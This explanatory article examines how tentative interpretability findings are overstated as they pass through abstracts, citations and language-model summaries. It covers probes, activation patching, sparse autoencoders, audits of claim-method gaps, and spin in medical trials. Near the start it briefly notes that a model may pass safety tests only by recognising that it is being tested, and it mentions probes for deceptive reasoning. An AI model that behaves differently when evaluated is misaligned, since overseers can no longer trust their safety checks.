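# How hedged interpretability findings become confident claims through citation and summarization

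## What makes an interpretability finding tentative, and how can a restatement overstate it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior through the computations of its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, so its developers can know exactly how they trained it and still not know how it arrives at an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes the aim as finding the algorithm that a model carries out, whereas older methods looked for neurons or pieces of input that correlate with its behavior.

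Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may pass a safety test only because it has learned to recognize tests, and that two models can reach identical answers by very different computations. Looking inside the models might distinguish such cases. The paper also says that whether this makes models safer in practice is largely untested.

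Many readers learn about interpretability findings secondhand, from an abstract, another paper's citation or a language model's summary. A restatement can overstate a finding by claiming more than the evidence supports. To notice this, a reader has to know what the evidence does support, which depends on the method.

### What the methods can and cannot show

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The methods below all work on these activations.

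A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 12 carries information about sentiment. She collects the layer's activations on a few thousand film reviews, labels each review positive or negative, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. If the prediction also works on reviews outside the training set, sentiment is decodable from layer 12.

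The probe establishes no more than that, because later layers may never use the information, or the probe may be detecting something correlated with sentiment, such as particular film titles. A flexible enough probe can also fit meaningless labels, so Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference between the two accuracies. Probes can still be useful despite these limits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) mentions probes for harmful content and for deceptive reasoning, and a dependable correlation may be enough for a probe used as an alarm.

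Activation patching is an experiment. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say a glowing review and a hostile one, copies some activations from one run into the other, lets the computation continue and measures how far the output moves. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, and $M$ for the measurement, for instance the model's preference for the word "positive" over "negative". The effect of a set of parts $S$ is then

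$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

which is the score of the untouched run minus the score of the run in which the borrowed activations $\tilde{h}_S$ replace those of $S$. A large effect shows that changing $S$ in this way changes the output. It shows this for the prompts the researcher tried; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise ties such results to "a specified distribution" of inputs.

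It does not show that $S$ is the only route to the behavior. Researchers often use patching to identify a circuit, a set of connected parts that they credit with some behavior, and Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in that behavior. A subtler problem appears in a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which Lin and Liu (2026) recount in *Position*. Patching along what looked like the right direction in a model's activations produced the expected change in behavior, but so did activating another direction at right angles to it. The effect was real, but it did not single out the direction the researchers had in mind.

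Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. In its standard form, training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features at all. Researchers, or a language model working for them, then read the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and give the feature a name.

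The formula rewards good reconstruction with few features, and many different dictionaries can score well on it. Barez and colleagues report that retraining with a different random seed often recovers fewer than half of the features, although the common and clear ones tend to be stable. Features can also have unexpected gaps, so one that appears to represent "starts with S" may not fire on the word "short" because a narrower feature fires instead. Researchers can therefore report that "this feature fires on angry reviews" from observation alone, but to claim that "the model has a concept of anger", they need at least a test in which they switch the feature off and on and observe what the model does.

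### The causal ladder

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ranking of causal questions.

| Rung | Question | The sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the two things go together? | "Sentiment is decodable from layer 12" |
| Intervention | Does changing one change the other? | "Changing this activation changes the output" |
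| Counterfactual | In this particular case, would the outcome have been different? | "Layer 12 computes sentiment" |

Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. In a worked example, Joshi and colleagues imagine a linear probe that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92 percent accuracy. Even 99 percent accuracy would support only the sentence in the top row. The sentence in the middle row requires an intervention, such as patching.

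"Layer 12 computes sentiment" needs its own rung because it implies a counterfactual. For a given review, the verdict would have been different if the layer had held other values while everything else stayed fixed, and no other part of the network would have compensated. Researchers can test this by patching, which reruns the same review with one activation altered. But Joshi and colleagues argue that a patch also disturbs how the rest of the network processes the altered value, so the result partly reflects the patching procedure, and that a true counterfactual needs a model of what stays fixed. Patching still seems to give some support to a narrow claim about a single run. It gives much less support to "computes", which readers will take as a claim about how the model works in general.

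The ladder gives a rough measure of overreach. The claim-method gap is the number of rungs by which a claim's wording exceeds what the method can establish, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. Reporting a probe result as "layer 12 computes sentiment" gives a gap of two, and reporting a patching result the same way gives a gap of one.

Joshi and colleagues place "predicts" and "correlates with" at the bottom of their coding scheme, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" in the middle, and "encodes", "represents" and "stores" at the top. They also place "the circuit" at the top, since the definite article suggests that there is only one.

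Not everybody reads these words the same way. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded", where P is some property, among the appropriate conclusions from a probe, because they take it to mean only that the information is present. Even Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent, since the checklist at the end of their paper files "X encodes Y" under association. A reader who doesn't know this convention may take "encodes" in a probing paper as a claim two rungs too high. If an audit of interpretability papers counts gaps, the count therefore depends on how the auditors read a handful of verbs.

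### Evidence, wording and acceptance

Researchers usually mark a claim as uncertain or limited with hedges such as "may", "suggests" or "in small models". Boosters such as "clearly" and "prove" do the opposite. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, draws on the linguist Ken Hyland to distinguish three things that are often all called "certainty".

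Epistemic certainty is how well the evidence supports a claim. Linguistic certainty is how strongly a publication words it. Social certainty is how far other researchers accept it. Ideally, the wording matches the evidence, and other researchers accept the claim to the same degree. But the three can change independently. A new experiment can strengthen or undermine a claim while the published sentence stays the same. Researchers can also come to treat the sentiment finding as settled because they have read it in many places, even if no new experiment has supported it.

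A missing hedge is therefore not a fault in itself. Thelwall used a language model to look for hedges in articles from eight journals. Nearly all the articles in most of the journals contained them, but they were less common in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal. He suggests that formal results may not need hedges. Unlike a proof, a finding from a probe trained on one model and one set of film reviews usually needs one.

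### How a restatement can change a finding

Hedges are only part of what a restatement can alter. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, compared findings in scientific papers with reports of the same findings in news articles and tweets, along four dimensions:

- Causality is the kind of relation that the sentence asserts, such as a correlation or a cause.
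- Certainty is the confidence it expresses.
- Generality is the range of cases it covers.
- Sensationalism is the use of urgent or exaggerated language to stir a reaction.

An invented finding from the sentiment example shows how each can change while the others stay nearly still.

| What changes | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | In one small language model, activity along a direction in layer 12 may be associated with the model's verdicts on film reviews. |
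| Causality | In one small language model, activity along a direction in layer 12 may drive the model's verdicts on film reviews. |
| Certainty | In one small language model, activity along a direction in layer 12 is associated with the model's verdicts on film reviews. |
| Generality | In language models, activity along a direction in a middle layer may be associated with the models' verdicts on text. |
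| Sensationalism | Researchers have cracked open the black box of one small language model and caught a direction in layer 12 whose activity may be associated with its verdicts on film reviews. |

A writer who changes the causality, certainty and generality together might write "A sentiment direction drives language models' verdicts on text." This is shorter than the original and reads better, and a copy editor would have no reason to question any word in it. But the writer has now claimed a causal effect that nobody tested and extended it to models that weren't examined.

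A restatement can strengthen a claim on one dimension and weaken it on another. In an example that Wührl and colleagues discuss, a paper reported a correlation between fathers talking about weight and their adolescent children dieting. The retelling was about parents and kids in general, and warned that such talk "could" lead to eating disorders. It was more general and more causal than the paper but less certain, because the paper had stated its correlation firmly and the retelling only speculated about a cause. Anyone who checked only for hedges would have judged the retelling more careful.

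Joshi and colleagues deal with the same problem by placing "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes" and recording the hedge separately. This coding rule is harsh on careful authors, but it separates what a sentence asserts from how confidently it asserts it.

These changes seem to be common, at least in writing for the public. In Wührl and colleagues' sample, the retelling of a computer-science finding was more certain than the paper in 43.5 percent of pairs, compared with roughly 30 percent in biology, medicine and psychology. The computer-science retellings were also more general in 42.9 percent of pairs, and turned a weaker claim into a causal one in 18.5 percent. But across all fields, 15 percent of the findings that a paper stated with certainty were retold as uncertain.

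These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed, with a kappa of about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures also describe news stories and tweets, so they may not apply to citations by other researchers, who know the field and have their own reasons to be careful.

Generality deserves particular attention in interpretability because so much of the work uses small models. Barez and colleagues preserve this kind of limit in their account of induction heads, which are model parts that help continue repeated sequences. They tie the causal evidence to a small, simplified model and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex. Someone who cites the account in half a sentence may well leave out this limit.

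### From a result to a shared belief

A claim can pass through seven stages, and its wording can change at each:

1. **Results.** The experiment yields a measurement, such as 92 percent accuracy on held-out reviews in one model.
2. **The paper's claims.** The researchers turn the number into a sentence and choose a verb for it.
3. **The abstract.** They compress the paper into a paragraph, where there is little room for limits.
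4. **Citation.** Another researcher restates the finding in a clause, usually in support of a different argument.
5. **Survey.** A reviewer puts it next to dozens of others, and some later readers will cite the survey instead of the paper.
6. **Machine summary.** A language model restates any of these texts for a user. Thelwall notes that copyright and paywalls can leave it with the abstract alone.
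7. **Shared belief.** Researchers take the claim for granted when they plan their own work, and no longer look it up.

Not every claim goes through all seven, or in this order. The chain is awkward to check because each writer may compare the new sentence only with the version immediately before it. A citation can match an abstract word for word and still overstate the experiment if the abstract already did. Several small changes can each look like fair paraphrase but together produce the sentence above about the sentiment direction.

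But later evidence can justify removing a hedge. Suppose other groups find the same direction in a dozen models of different sizes, intervene on it, and see the verdicts change each time. A writer can then drop "may" and replace "is associated with" with "influences", but should cite the later experiments along with the original. A restatement overstates a finding if it claims more than the evidence available at the time of writing supports. Comparing it only with the first paper's wording would wrongly count justified updates as overstatements.

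A sentence can fail the same test even if nobody has altered it. According to Lin and Liu, early work on sparse autoencoders treated individual features as basic units without stating that as an assumption. In 2025 Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, and that features from the larger one could be broken down into combinations of simpler ones. An author who copies a 2023 sentence about "the model's basic features" word for word is therefore claiming more than the evidence now supports.

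## Do interpretability papers claim more than their methods show?

Two groups audited interpretability papers in 2026, and both found claims stronger than the methods support. Joshi and colleagues examined 50 papers and found this gap in about half of the claims, though that share varies a lot depending on who counts. Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, but they misdescribe at least two of the papers they cover.

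### How the pilot study counted gaps

Joshi and colleagues report their pilot study in an appendix. They took 186 claims from 50 conference papers, workshop papers and preprints dated 2021 to 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method, so the sample isn't random, and they have not published the list.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation. It read each paper in full, copied out claims word for word and gave each one two positions on the causal ladder. The method rung is the highest rung that the experiment can support:

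- Rung 1 covers methods that only observe, such as probes and plots of a model's attention.
- Rung 2 covers methods that interfere, such as patching, ablation (switching a component off) and steering (adding a direction to the activations to push the output one way).
- Rung 3 covers tests that a component is necessary or that a mechanism is the only one.

The claim rung depends on the words of the sentence, which the model looked up in a list of verbs and phrases. The gap score is then

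$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

Suppose a paper concludes from high probe accuracy that the model encodes X. The probe is on rung 1 and "encodes" is on rung 3, so the formula gives max(0, 3 − 1) = 2. If the researchers had instead patched the activations and written only that the activations "predict" the output, the difference would be −1, which the formula raises to 0. An understated claim therefore can't offset an overstated one elsewhere in the paper.

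Joshi and colleagues dropped one claim because it rested on conceptual analysis. The other 185 came out like this:

| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% | The wording matches the method |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% | A patching result becomes "performs" or "the circuit" |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% | A probing result becomes "encodes" |

Of the 185 claims, 99 (53.5 percent) had a gap, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 percent. The interval is wide partly because claims from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than 185 claims from separate papers would.

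Papers that search for circuits had the highest average rate, at 64 percent across 16 papers. The average was 50 percent for papers on where a model stores facts, 45 percent for evaluation papers, 35 percent for applied papers and 47 percent for the rest. Some of these groups are very small, with only three papers on stored facts, but the low rate for applied work makes sense. Engineers who write that "probes fail to generalise" are describing how a system performed, so they have little need for verbs like "computes".

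Of the 186 claims, 36 rested on rung 1 (observational) methods, 150 on rung 2 and none on rung 3. Every sentence with a rung 3 verb therefore counted as a gap, however good the experiment was. Two-rung gaps made up only 12.4 percent of all claims, but they all came from the 36 observational claims, nearly two thirds of which (23) used rung 3 wording.

### How firm is the figure?

Joshi and colleagues tested how much the result depends on their list of verbs. In 12 of the 99 claims, the only sign of a gap was the word "the" or a conventional verb. Counting those 12 as having no gap lowers the rate to 47 percent, and they call the range from 47 to 54 percent robust.

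That range looks too narrow, because the choice of annotator affects the result more than the 12 claims do. When seven language models re-annotated all the claims with the same codebook, DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4 percent of them and Mistral Large in 65.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, also one of the seven, found gaps in 41.9 percent with a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5 percent in the original session, where it could search for papers and people oversaw the work. All three replication figures fall outside the confidence interval, which accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. The seven rates average about 51 percent, so "roughly half" is a fair summary, but the decimal places mean very little.

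The models disagreed mostly about the claims' language. On a scale like kappa's, their agreement was 0.66 for the method rung and 0.56 for the claim rung, which fell below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models agreed on whether a claim had any gap in only 47.8 percent of cases. Higher agreement wouldn't have shown that the ratings were correct, because the models learned from overlapping text that includes interpretability papers and could share the same misreadings.

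A check of 43 claims against the original papers was more reassuring, as 84 percent needed no correction. Most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. But in two cases the annotator had overlooked an intervention and rated the method too low, a mistake that can make a paper seem to claim more than its methods show.

The study also can't show whether papers lose their hedges, because a hedge lowers only the annotator's confidence score and leaves the claim on the same rung. A paper with "the circuit" in its abstract and "other circuits may exist" in its discussion gets the same rung as one that never mentions other circuits. The annotator noted an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. Authors may rarely hedge such claims, but the notes are not a systematic count, and authors often put a claim's limits in a different paragraph.

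The 53.5 percent figure reflects how strongly a reader could take the sentences, which Joshi and colleagues call "surface-level interpretive risk". They did not try to measure what the sentences were intended to mean or whether the findings were right.

### What happens if the caveat goes missing

Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the gap rate as a sign that the field's findings can't be trusted. One of the papers they used to calibrate the annotation describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a network had learned. That claim is stronger than ablation and weight analysis can justify, yet several groups have independently replicated the findings. A paper can also have a gap of zero and be wrong, for example if a modestly worded probe result was a fluke.

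Writers could easily repeat the number without the warning. An accurate report would be, "In about half of 185 claims from 50 papers, a language model judged the wording open to a stronger causal reading than the method supports." A citing author short of space might write, "More than half of interpretability claims go beyond their evidence." Someone who reads only that might write, "More than half of interpretability findings are unsupported."

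The shortened sentence leaves out the annotator and the sample, and presents a possible reading as a fact about the claims. The last version describes experiments instead of verbs. It misreports the pilot study, although the number hasn't changed, and it would count the replicated algorithm paper as unsupported.

Quantum Zeitgeist's popular account, *AI Insights Need Proof to Stay Reliable*, already goes some way in this direction. The writer begins by saying that interpretability research "frequently suffers from" overstated causal claims, and leaves out the caveat. The writer adds that pressure to publish has "encouraged speculation over careful analysis", though the pilot study didn't measure motives. The paper's own abstract gave some basis for the opening statement, since it includes the phrase "causal interpretations that outrun the evidence" without the caveat. The abstract on the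 website of ICML, a machine learning conference, now has "causal language that outruns the evidence", which is closer to what Joshi and colleagues measured.

### Validation is not identification

A paper could be carefully worded and still fail to explain why its evidence points to one mechanism and not another. Lin and Liu raise this concern using the idea of identification from econometrics. A causal claim is identified if the data, together with some stated assumptions, leave only one answer. A validation metric scores how well a proposed mechanism does on some test. Lin and Liu's slogan, "validation is not identification", means that a high score does not by itself rule out other mechanisms that would have scored just as well.

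*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of a model with two identical circuits running side by side, which gets the right answer if either one works. If a researcher finds one circuit and switches off everything else, the model still performs perfectly. The circuit gets a perfect score for faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model), even though the researcher has missed half of the mechanism.

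If the researcher switches off only one circuit, the result misleads her in the opposite direction. The other circuit takes over and the output stays the same, so the circuit she removed looks irrelevant. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which can miss causes when several are each enough to produce the effect.

Similar problems arise in real models. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its decision depends on the cues that changed that decision. Three methods, including a patch that visibly changed the explanation, each produced a number that looked like causal evidence. All three failed controls that checked for less interesting reasons for the same number. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a related point about attention heads, the components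 that move information between positions in a text. Researchers may still not know what a head does after showing that it matters for a behavior, carries decodable information and has an effect they can remove and restore.

Lin and Liu asked four questions about ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simpler causal model. One person coded the papers.

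| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | 2 make an explicit claim without a basis, 8 only imply one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None has a dedicated section, 6 discuss them partly, 4 not at all |
| Could a test in the paper have refuted the claim? | None has such a test, 3 have a sensitivity analysis, 7 have neither |
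| Does a validation score stand in for an identification argument? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Both papers that kept validation and identification apart were written to expose failures of the methods. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and say the counts don't estimate how common the problem is in the field. The missing sections are also weaker evidence against the papers than they seem, because interpretability papers don't customarily include them and an author can discuss an assumption under another heading.

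The extended audit covered 30 papers, which two people coded independently. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of identification, depending on whether the coders' disagreements were resolved for or against the paper. No paper had a dedicated section on assumptions.

But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract doesn't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the result would probably have been zero out of 30 whatever the papers contained. The count of 19 to 26 has a similar problem, since an abstract may report a good score and leave out caveats that take up a page of the paper. The coders could properly judge only the abstracts themselves, and 18 to 22 of those only implied their causal claims.

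Lin and Liu disclose all this, describing the larger audit as a check on the part of a paper that readers see first and warning against reading it as a full-text result. But their abstract says that dedicated sections "are absent", and one of their figures gives the result as "0/30 papers". This is much the same mismatch between wording and method that they criticize in others. Their full-text evidence covers the original ten papers.

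The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper discloses its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that the poor agreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in a recognizable form. It may equally show that the coding rules were vague, or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

### Checking the audit against two of its papers

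*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang and colleagues, is one of the ten papers, and Lin and Liu return to it several times. It studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts which of two names comes next. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model should continue with "Mary". Lin and Liu write that the researchers patched 10 attention heads. Wang and colleagues report a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, and the paper's conference listing gives 28.

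Lin and Liu make a more serious error when they write that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues found one when they switched off all the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, to make sure they hadn't missed any. To their surprise, performance fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit and then designed a test for any routes they had still missed.

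The test removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compares what is left:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ measures how strongly the model favors the right name over the wrong one, on average. If the model can also do the task without the circuit, removing certain heads will badly damage the circuit's performance but leave the model working. Wang and colleagues found only a small difference in $F$ between the circuit and the model when they removed heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is large compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. They write in the introduction that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", and the abstract mentions remaining gaps.

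Lin and Liu coded the paper by Wang and colleagues as having no test that could refute its claim, which is hard to reconcile with a test that the circuit partly failed. They are right that Wang and colleagues do not list their assumptions in one place. The later objection by Makelov and colleagues is narrower than the one that Wang and colleagues tested, since it concerns patches along a chosen direction that activate a dormant route. Lin and Liu say that the paper should have tested whether the circuit accounts for all the routes, but the completeness test was an attempt to do that.

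Lin and Liu are not much more accurate about *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They say it attributed behavior to individual features in GPT-2 and assumed that each feature was indivisible and had a single meaning. The model was actually a small one-layer network that the researchers had trained themselves.

Bricken and colleagues also take "an agnostic position" on whether models are made of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They show single features splitting into several as the dictionary grows, so they hardly assumed that features were indivisible. They tested whether features had a single meaning, for instance by checking how often an "Arabic script" feature fired on Arabic script, and they admit choosing these examples because they were easy to analyze. Lin and Liu's complaint that early sparse autoencoder work treated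 features as basic units without saying so does not fit this paper well, though their worry has some basis, because the paper does conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features".

Two poor descriptions don't show that the other eight are wrong. Lin and Liu have released their notes on each paper so that others can challenge the coding. Until someone does, it seems best to treat the individual codes as one reader's opinion.

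### Do specialists read the words correctly?

Joshi and colleagues themselves offer the best defense of the audited papers. Neuroscientists and engineers often say "the circuit" when they mean the circuit they found, just as a doctor who points to "the fracture" on an X-ray isn't claiming it is the only one. Similarly, "encodes" is often shorthand for "can be decoded from". If these are naming conventions, a specialist who sees that the evidence came from a probe will automatically read "encodes" in that narrower sense.

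There is some evidence that specialists use the words this way. Barez and colleagues accept "is encoded" as a conclusion from a probe, and *What Would Falsify It?* describes probing methods as criteria "for encoding rather than for causal relevance". In that usage, "the model encodes X" leaves open whether the model uses X. Readers who share that usage will put the sentence on rung 1, which removes the gap of two.

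It's less clear how far this defense extends. Joshi and colleagues found that only 12 of the 99 gaps rest entirely on "the" or a conventional verb, although a broader list of conventions would cover more. Causal words are also harder to dismiss as mere names in a field that aims to give causal explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes causal explanation in its definition of the field, so a reader can reasonably take "this head computes X" as a causal claim.

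Even specialists can misread "the circuit." *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis of one model on one task. Two analyses picked at random led to different claims about 73 percent of the time. The most common claim, from 41 percent of the analyses, was that the behavior was spread over many components in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 percent, was that it was in a few components in the late layers. So an expert who understands "the circuit" as "the circuit this team found" also needs to know how the team looked for it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) similarly warns that neat stories about small circuits can mislead if a paper leaves out important checks.

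At most, then, the defense covers people who know the methods and read enough of the paper to see which one the researchers used. Joshi and colleagues worry about everyone else, including readers who skim an abstract and policymakers who cite a paper. A researcher from another field may know what "causes" means in her own work but not know that "encodes" is supposed to be weaker.

Language models are another kind of reader that may not follow the convention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, about the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The answer calls the circuit "compact", though the researchers had called it large, and lists its "canonical heads". It also credits the work to Anthropic, though most of the team was from Redwood Research. This is one answer from one model, but the defense doesn't cover a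 word like "canonical". Wang and colleagues had written only "a circuit" in their title. A user who read only GPT-5's answer would have little reason to suspect that the circuit had failed its hardest test.

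## Are abstracts more confident than the papers they summarize?

Many people who use a paper read only its abstract, which is usually free even when the article is behind a paywall. Researchers may leave out caveats because they have to fit months of work into about 200 words and want people to read on. The best evidence on whether they do comes from medicine, where trials follow a format that makes one kind of overstatement fairly easy to spot.

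### Spin in reports of medical trials

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a comparison. They normally choose one main measure of success, the primary outcome. If the groups don't differ significantly on it, the trial hasn't shown that the new treatment is better. Some researchers still present such a trial as favorable to the treatment, which medical researchers call spin.

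Boutron and colleagues, in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), define spin as reporting that presents the treatment as beneficial despite a statistically nonsignificant result, or that distracts readers from that result. Their definition applies to authors "whatever their motive", so a finding of spin isn't an accusation of dishonesty. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives typical forms, such as reporting only the secondary outcomes that reached significance, concentrating on a subgroup of patients, or leaving out safety data.

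Common definitions of spin also cover causal claims that a study's design can't support and findings extrapolated too far, according to *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). By that standard, a paper contains spin if it concludes from a probe that a layer "computes" sentiment.

Yun and colleagues reprint an abstract from a trial of two treatments for advanced breast cancer in 400 women. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.14. This means treatment A could plausibly have done anything from cutting the rate of progression by 26 percent to raising it by 14 percent. The trial's researchers concluded that A was "at least as effective as comparator B" and that the results slightly favored it. The abstract included all the numbers a careful reader needed, and the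 spin was mostly in how the researchers described them.

Boutron and colleagues identified 72 trials with non-significant primary outcomes among 616 reports from December 2006, and two readers checked each of the 72 for spin. Richard Krasuski and colleagues later did a similar check of 93 cardiology trials, in a review covered by CRTonline. The table gives the share of papers with spin in each part of the paper.

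| Where the spin appeared | 72 trials from December 2006 | 93 cardiology trials |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Results in the abstract | 37.5% | 41% |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 58% | 48% |
| Results in the main text | 29% | 38% |
| Conclusions in the main text | 50% | 54% |

In the 2006 trials, spin was more common in the abstract's conclusions than in the main text's, but only by six papers. In cardiology, Krasuski and colleagues found the reverse, with at least some spin in 57 percent of abstracts and 67 percent of main texts, although a longer text has more places for spin to appear. Spin is common in abstracts, but these two reviews don't establish that it is more common there than in main texts.

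Newer reviews suggest the problem persists. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022) reports spin in 31 of 59 articles, and *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) reports it in 40 of 51 abstracts. In the dentistry abstracts, the most common form of spin in the results was to report that patients had improved since the start of the trial, though patients in the comparison group may have improved too.

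All these figures describe trials that missed their main target, where the temptation to spin the results is greatest. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) covers 70 trials with press releases, whether or not they succeeded, and reports spin in 40 percent of their abstract conclusions.

### Does spin change what readers believe?

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested this with a randomized trial. They took 30 abstracts with spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original's length. They also replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A". They gave 150 clinicians an original abstract and another 150 a rewritten one. All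 300 had research experience, having written trial reports, worked as trial investigators or reviewed grants.

On a scale of 0 to 10, the clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without. The difference of 0.71 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Both averages were low, and spin seems to have raised the clinicians' ratings only slightly.

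The comparison may also slightly overstate the effect of spin, because some of the 0.71 points could come from rewritten abstracts that were too negative. In the breast cancer example, the new conclusion was that treatment A "was not more effective". Many readers will take that to mean the trial ruled out a benefit, which it didn't, since the interval extends down to 0.74.

Clinicians who read the spun abstracts rated the trials about 0.6 points less rigorous, so they may have noticed a problem. They still rated the treatments higher and were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. That interest gives researchers an incentive to spin their abstracts. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (2025) suggests a similar incentive, although exciting results might lead to both the promotional language and the citations.

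The ASCO Post reported that the researchers in the trial had rewritten abstracts to add spin, when they had actually rewritten them to remove it. The difference matters because the spin that influenced the clinicians came from real published abstracts and was not invented for the experiment.

### Comparing sections of the same paper

Spin reviews look for particular faults in one kind of trial. Thelwall asked more generally whether researchers state their main result more strongly in some parts of a paper than in others. He gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. He asked it to identify the main result and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the author claimed it in the abstract, in the discussion and in the conclusions.

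The articles came from the eight journals mentioned earlier, which cover fields from agronomy to the humanities. Many papers lack one of the three sections, so he got a full set of ratings for only 14,149 of about 34,000 articles.

In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals, where the three sections scored about the same. In some journals, the conclusions scored higher than the abstract. Thelwall notes that an earlier study of Spanish business journals also found more hedging in discussions than in conclusions.

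This pattern is plausible, since researchers usually raise other explanations and admit limits in the discussion. But those caveats also make the ratings harder to interpret. If the same sentence appeared in the abstract and the discussion, the model might rate it lower in the discussion because three paragraphs of caveats follow it. The abstract would still mislead someone who read nothing else, even though the claim is worded the same way in both sections.

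Thelwall acknowledges that he used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, MDPI. He didn't compare the ratings with human ones because he wanted to know how language models rate the strength of a claim. That is reasonable for his purpose, but people might not see the same differences. The model's ratings may partly reflect a common belief that abstracts are more confident than discussions.

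The model also rated all three sections in a single pass, with the whole article as input. Thelwall worries that a language model given only the abstract will be overconfident about the finding. His experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't test it, because the model never received an abstract by itself.

### Hedging in machine-learning abstracts

None of Thelwall's journals is devoted to machine learning, where most interpretability researchers publish. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four of the main machine learning conferences, dated 2020 to 2025. It splits them at ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and counts how often ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", appear in the abstracts.

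The rate of ten hedging words in abstracts fell 23 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Over the same period, the rate of seven assertive words, such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000. The average abstract has 177 words, so hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Most abstracts in both periods contained none of the ten hedging words.

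The change is small, but with so many papers it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Jang and colleagues report an effect size of −0.081, which means that if someone drew one abstract at random from each period, the older one would have the higher rate of hedging about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The decline also appears within NeurIPS (31 percent) and ICLR (21 percent), the two conferences with papers from both periods, so it isn't just a result of different conferences entering the sample.

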